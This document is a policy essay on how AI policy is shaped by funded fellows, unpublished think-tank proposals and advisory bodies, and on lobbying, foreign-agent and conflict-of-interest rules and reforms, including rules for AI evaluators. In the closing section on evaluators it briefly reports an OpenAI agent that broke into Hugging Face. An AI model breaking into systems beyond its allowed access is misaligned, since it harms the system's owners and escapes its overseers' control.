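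Campaigning and private advice can also work together, as they do at ControlAI. Public debate can establish that voters want something done, and private technical advice can follow without deciding the aim. This depends on the debate coming first, and when RAND's licensing proposal reached aides in April 2023, the public argument over licensing had hardly begun.

### A named fellow and an unpublished proposal

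Suppose two senators each introduce an AI bill in March, with a hearing in May and a vote in September. Both bills require a licence for models above the same threshold of computing power.

In the first office, a fellow drafted the threshold and the legislative director approved it. The senator's website names the fellow, the placement body that pays the fellow's salary, and the foundation that provides most of that body's funding. Open debate still matters for this bill, so the first premise holds. The second premise mostly fails. People can't read the fellow's memos, but they can see who is advising the senator and who is paying, and they have six months to challenge the threshold. A reporter can ask the senator whether the foundation has a view on licensing. Nobody is disguising where the advice came from, so the narrower version of the third premise fails too.

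The charge against this fellow is weak, even if the threshold turns out to be badly chosen. It is still fair to object that universities and small developers couldn't afford to send a fellow of their own. Publishing the funder's name doesn't fix that unequal access, but unequal access doesn't show that anyone bypassed public debate.

In the second office, an aide copied the threshold from a think tank's unpublished proposal. The think tank had sent it to several dozen aides the previous autumn and asked them to keep it and its source private. The senator presents the bill as the office's own work. At the hearing in May, an expert from the think tank testifies that the threshold is about right, and the committee treats the testimony as independent confirmation.

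The second premise holds in this case. Outsiders could not see the proposal while staff were deciding what to put in the bill, and they still can't find out who wrote the threshold. The hearing also provides the pretence that Warren's definition requires. A university that expects to need a licence gets five minutes to object, but it doesn't know that the expert testifying beside it wrote the text under discussion. Senators may not know this either, and so may mistake the expert's testimony for independent support for the bill.

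The second senator gains nothing from having the same threshold as the first, even if it is a good one. If a technical review later found it exactly right, the university would still have lost its chance to question the author. The senators could not have known that they were relying on a single source, so they were lucky that its advice was good.

RAND's 2023 proposal resembles the second case in its secrecy, but here nobody has shown that any office copied it into a bill. Critics can therefore object to the method but can't yet point to a decision the proposal shaped.

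The form of help doesn't determine whether it bypasses public deliberation. If the first office had removed the funder's name from its website and slipped the fellow's clause into a defence bill four days before the vote, the charge of bypassing deliberation would be nearly as strong against the fellow as against the proposal. If the think tank had published its proposal on the day it wrote to the aides, critics would have had from the autumn until the following September to find its mistakes.

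## Rules on outside access and proposals to change them

Legislators wrote most of the rules on outside influence for paid lobbyists, standing committees and agents of foreign governments. Fellows, appointees and think-tank experts don't fit these categories well, so a rule that covers one of these routes into government usually misses the other two. The ethics rules for fellows in an office or agency, described earlier, add some protection but give the public little information about donors.

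### Who counts as a lobbyist in Washington

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the US federal government to register and file regular reports. According to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists must register only if an employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends about a fifth of their time on lobbying over three months, and the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

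Suppose a think tank pays a researcher $180,000 a year, and the researcher spends one day a week drafting an AI bill and promoting it to congressional staff. The think tank pays about $9,000 a quarter in salary for that time. It could avoid registering its lobbying unless a colleague did the same.

The act also exempts much of what think tanks do, including published work, testimony to Congress and written answers to an official's request for specific information, according to the text on GovInfo. RAND has said that it contributed to Biden's AI order at policymakers' request, so any written answers it gave them might be exempt. The licensing proposal that its researcher sent to about 40 aides fits the exemptions less well, because it was not published and no one has shown that it was requested. Whether it required registration would depend on the time and money spent on it.

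The act covers contacts with anyone "functioning in the capacity of an employee" of a member of Congress, which includes a Horizon fellow in a Senate office. If someone from Horizon or Coefficient Giving urged a fellow to change a bill, that could be a lobbying contact, but the fellow's own advice to the senator normally would not be.

In the executive branch, the Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with the White House, political appointees and the most senior military officers. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) excludes most career civil servants, however senior. A think tank could therefore spend months advising the government scientists who design AI tests without making a lobbying contact under the act.

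Donors can also go unnamed in the reports, because a registered group must name an outside organisation that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying only if that organisation also helps to plan or direct the work.

### What charities may spend

American charities may lobby, but tax law limits how much. A charity that chooses to be judged by its spending may use 20% of the first $500,000 for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in all. One that spends $10 million a year, roughly what Horizon received in annual grants between 2022 and 2024, could spend $650,000 on lobbying.

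Nonpartisan research doesn't count towards the limit, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly. Technical advice that a committee requests in writing doesn't count either. Private foundations face a stricter rule and pay a tax on money they earmark for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limit.

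These limits restrict spending on campaigns for particular bills, but donors can still choose which subjects get researched. The limits have little effect on fellowships, because a fellow works for the host office, not as the charity's advocate.

### Open meetings for advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act comes closest to meeting the four tests used here. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* lists its main requirements as a public charter, advance notice of meetings, open meetings and a membership balanced in "the points of view represented".

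The U.S. Code's definition of an advisory committee covers groups that advise the president or federal agencies. It does not cover the Senate's AI Insight Forums, which advised Congress, or a single expert briefing a single official. It also excludes committees made up entirely of federal officers and employees, which probably exempts the four officials who lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A group that an outside body sets up falls under the act only if the government "utilizes" it. *What Policies Apply to Advisory Committees Established Within the Executive Branch?*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits this to groups that officials actually manage or control, so an agency can rely heavily on a think tank's panel without opening the panel's meetings to the public.

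Officials can also dispute that the act applies. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future weapons whose announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead defence contractors. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), which the three watchdog groups filed in November, alleges that the panel had already met at least twice in private without complying with the act. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said in Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026) that the Pentagon was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service".

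The panel's report is due on 28 January 2027, and a court may not rule before then. The watchdogs do have a law to sue under, but people excluded from private briefings have no equivalent.

### Cruz and the foreign-agent law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign "principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and pay. In November 2024 Ted Cruz asked the department whether the law applied to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that now runs a summer fellowship in Washington.

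In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that GovAI's leaders were based in Britain and that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". He listed GovAI's public comments on federal AI policy, its appearance at an Insight Forum, its staff's meetings with Washington policymakers and a San Francisco conference it was hosting with the British government's AI Safety Institute. The law exempts scholarly work, but Cruz argued that any political activity forfeits the exemption.

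The political argument in Cruz's letter is stronger than its evidence that GovAI was a foreign agent. FARA applies when someone acts under a foreign principal's direction or with its financial backing. Cruz showed that GovAI had a research collaboration and a joint event with the British institute, but neither proves that the British government directed GovAI's work in Washington. GovAI could itself have been the principal, with its American staff as the agents, since the law also covers foreign private organisations. But agents of private foreign bodies can often avoid FARA by registering as ordinary lobbyists.

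GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (*Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*). The Justice Department did not immediately respond to FedScoop. Three months later, under a new administration, the department limited criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*, but the department has also issued opinions that narrow some exemptions. In August 2026 it said it was considering final rules that would widen the exemptions companies and law firms commonly use (Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026)).

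Congressional interest has since moved towards China. In July 2026 six House Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran, asked the department to investigate foreign-linked groups that oppose American AI infrastructure, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lance Gooden (2026). Gooden has also introduced a bill that would make think tanks disclose large gifts from foreign governments and political parties. The bill wouldn't require them to disclose gifts from the network's main donors, who are American.

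### Britain's registers

Britain's lobbying act of 2014 set up a register for consultant lobbyists, meaning people paid to contact ministers or permanent secretaries for a client. The register left out staff who lobby for their own employer, and contact with MPs, peers and most officials. ControlAI's employees could therefore hold more than 160 meetings with parliamentarians without appearing on it.

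Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually every quarter, with a few words on the purpose of each. A reader can learn that a minister met a think tank "to discuss AI", but not what the think tank proposed. Special advisers, the political staff whom ministers choose without open competition, must declare their interests, and the government publishes their names and pay bands. The lists generally leave out their meetings with campaigners or companies.

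The rules for expert advisers depend on how ministers appoint them. A post advertised under the public appointments code has a published process, but ministers can also appoint someone directly to a short-term role, as they seem to have done with Ian Hogarth. Britain has better rules for staff in Parliament, because an MP who accepts help from a worker paid by an outside body has to register it if it is worth more than a modest sum.

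The rules cover the three routes as follows:

| Rule | Fellows | Advisers and appointees | Private briefings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lobbying disclosure | Fellows count as people others may lobby | Exempts work on official advisory committees | Covered above the time and spending thresholds |
| US charity limits | Little effect | Little effect | Cap lobbying, not research |
| US advisory-committee law | Not covered | Covers groups with outside members that advise the executive | Covered only if officials set up or control a group |
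| US foreign-agent law | Only with a foreign principal | Only with a foreign principal | Only with a foreign principal |
| UK lobbying register | Not covered | Not covered | Consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries |
| UK meeting lists | Not covered | Not designed for them | Ministers' meetings, with little detail |

### Naming the money behind a fellow

The cheapest reform would require every congressional office to publish who pays its fellows. *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs* sets out this proposal, which Tim Stretton made to a House committee. The House kept no records on fellows, so Stretton asked it to adopt the Senate's forms and put them online. People could read the Senate's forms only by visiting an office in the Capitol complex.

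Copying the Senate's disclosure system would not be enough. POGO examined 2,014 Senate forms going back to 1988 and found that about 16% didn't give the source of the fellow's pay. In one programme, 76% of the fellows who had worked in Senate offices had no paperwork on file. Other forms named an intermediary as the payer. One fellow listed the American Association for the Advancement of Science when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' professional body with its own policy aims.

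Horizon's fellows would raise the same problem, since a form naming only Horizon would leave out Good Ventures. A useful rule would require the office to name the body that pays the salary and any donor that supplied more than, say, a tenth of that body's income in the previous year. Horizon's accountant could fill in the form in an afternoon. The public would then learn who funds a placement when it starts, instead of from tax filings after it has ended.

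One objection is that publicity could expose junior staff to abuse, a real danger after the administration's campaign against effective altruists. To protect them, the register could leave out fellows' names and list only the office, the subject and the funders. A donor could also stay anonymous by giving through a donor-advised fund, so the rule would have to require the intermediary to disclose the original donor or refuse the money.

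Disclosure rules for hearings have the same gap. POGO's *Strengthening Congressional Committee Rules* describes House rules that made outside witnesses disclose federal grants and recent payments from foreign governments. The rules did not cover private American donors, so a think-tank witness could discuss AI licensing without mentioning a foundation that was funding research on it.

### Keeping fellows away from their funders' subjects

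Stretton's 2023 proposal would in effect extend the House's existing ban on work that benefits a fellow's sponsor. The ban would also cover the sponsor's funders and subjects those funders merely care about. POGO argued in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* that nobody could properly oversee even the existing ban while the House required no disclosure.

POGO tried a version of this when it ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019. Its fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO, and finalists disclosed their affiliations. Some had to sell assets or stay out of certain work. POGO also limited its conversations with fellows to matters such as pay and administration. Stretton reported that none of this was an undue burden.

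A strict ban would restrict subject specialists much more. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists programmes run by the Biophysical Society, the energy group ClearPath and many others. Under such a ban, a ClearPath fellow could be kept away from energy bills.

Stretton anticipated this objection and answered that fellowships exist to educate fellows, "not to provide free labor for congressional offices". That is a fair reading of the rules, but it poorly describes what offices want, since they ask Horizon for fellows who already understand AI. A narrower ban seems more practical. Fellows could work on their subject but not on any bill that a major funder is lobbying for or would profit from, and funders could not discuss legislation with them. POGO already follows the rule on funders, and adopting it would take almost no effort.

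### Pooled money with a limit on each donor

A pooled fund would take money from many donors, publish every contribution and let a board that no donor appoints choose the fellows. Scientific societies already share the cost of the AAAS fellowships, though each may choose its own fellow.

The board would need to limit each donor's share, or one donor could keep its influence by threatening to leave. A limit could also reduce total funding. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of the $30.1 million in grants that Horizon received between 2022 and 2024, and other donors gave the remaining $18.3 million. Under a 20% limit, Good Ventures could have given only about $4.6 million, and the total would have fallen by roughly a quarter, to $22.9 million, unless other donors had made up the difference.

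Donors may also give less when they lose control over the money. A pool can have many contributors who all have the same worries about AI. The limit would work better if the fund also had to attract donors with different priorities, such as civil rights foundations, but nobody can make them contribute.

### Publicly paid experts

Congress could reduce its need for donors by paying for its own experts, and it has already experimented with this. TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) describes the Technology and National Security Fellowship, which Senators Tom Cotton and Jeanne Shaheen wrote into the 2020 defence bill. The Pentagon and Congress jointly run the fellowship, which places recent science and engineering graduates on Capitol Hill. The testimony also describes how TechCongress fellows helped pilot a Congressional Digital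 Service, an idea that House leaders of both parties supported.

Public funding also creates conflicts of interest. A fellow in a programme that the Pentagon helps run may work for legislators who oversee the Pentagon. A congressional technology office would avoid this because Congress would employ its staff. Committees could request studies from the office, and anyone could read and dispute them.

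A modern Office of Technology Assessment would cost an estimated $100 million, compared with Wilson's request for $1 million and six staff. The same $100 million would pay for about 650 people at the cost of a standard Horizon fellow (about $153,000 in salary, benefits and allowances), or more than one for every member of Congress. A central office would probably employ far fewer people and spend much of the money on studies.

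The harder objection is that a future majority could abolish the new office, just as an earlier one abolished the old. Salaries are another problem, because Horizon's senior rapid response fellows start at $250,000, well above what most public employers can offer. The office would also hire from the same small pool of AI specialists, some of whom the network trained. Its advantage is that elected members would control its budget and its reports would be open to challenge.

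### Open recruitment and citizens' assemblies

Governments could advertise seats on AI advisory bodies, publish the selection criteria and list each member's interests from the first day. This would have given the critics of Britain's taskforce much of what they wanted. But a proper competition takes months, and officials facing a new risk may need advice within weeks. In urgent cases, a government could appoint people directly for six months and then advertise their seats.

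Open recruitment won't produce balance by itself. People who already work on catastrophic risk are more likely to apply to a body on catastrophic risk, and trade unionists may not think it is meant for them. Selectors would need to reserve some seats for other kinds of expertise, which American law already implies by requiring a balance of viewpoints.

Citizens' assemblies go further by giving a say to people who would never apply. Organisers draw members by lottery to match the population, pay them for their time, let them question experts over several weekends and ask them for recommendations. In early 2024, while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened 60 people this way to discuss AI. Unlike a poll, an assembly can show what people want after they have heard the arguments against their first opinion.

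An assembly's balance depends on which witnesses it hears, though, and outside funding can raise doubts about how they were chosen. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned Climate Assembly UK in 2019. It cost about £520,000, and £400,000 of that came from two foundations, one of which funds climate campaigns. If Coefficient Giving paid for an assembly on AI, critics would reasonably ask who had picked the witnesses. A parliament could afford to pay the full cost itself.

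Legislators object that voters elected them, not the assembly. An assembly's advice would not bind them, so the objection is weak unless ministers promise in advance to adopt whatever it recommends. A more common problem is that the government thanks the members and does nothing. Requiring governments to answer each recommendation in writing within a few months would be a small burden and would let the public judge the answers.

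### Who may evaluate the AI companies

Conflict-of-interest rules can also exclude most of the people who know the subject. For example, in November 2026 ethanelasky described draft federal conditions for "independent verification organizations" that would require for-profit status and a waiting period before hiring from leading AI companies, and would bar money from funders linked to those companies. The account is second-hand, and the draft may have changed since.

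Besides METR and Apollo Research, the post names Transluce and Goodfire as organisations at risk of exclusion, and these four make up much of the experienced field. Different conditions would exclude different organisations. The first alone would exclude METR, which is a nonprofit. The waiting period would apply even to people who own no shares in their old employer. The post argues that the scheme would favour newer commercial evaluators such as Vals AI, and that a company could point to its evaluator's government approval instead of choosing the best evaluator.

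The author clearly sympathizes with the bodies at risk, but the worries about expertise and independence are sound. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, and OpenAI paid for the credits. An investigator that needs the company's help to pay for an investigation is vulnerable, even if it behaves impeccably.

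The for-profit condition does not address this and may make it worse, since a commercial evaluator has at least as much reason as a nonprofit to keep its biggest client happy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors can come to depend on regular contracts from one AI company, and that staff recruited from AI companies may still hold shares they can't yet sell.

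Waiting periods have stronger precedent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group worried about catastrophic AI risk, criticised draft European rules for looking back only 12 months when judging whether an expert is independent. It pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. Part of the network therefore wants longer separation from industry, while another part fears that separation will exclude its best evaluators. Medicine can require three years because universities and hospitals employ thousands of qualified people who have never worked for a drug company, whereas few people outside the leading AI companies have worked on models as large as theirs.

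In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for verification organisations and another creating a registry of AI evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Stan reports that the state is to certify verifiers by 2028. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether companies should have to let evaluators work inside them.

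Other proposals would change how evaluators are funded. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose the firms that do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests tying several years of company funding to model access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

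Congress could let METR and the others qualify if their staff sold any shares in AI companies, stayed off cases involving a recent employer and published every source of income. These conditions would deal with the money more directly than a ban on certain donors would. A former OpenAI researcher, for example, could investigate Google at once but would have to wait before investigating OpenAI.
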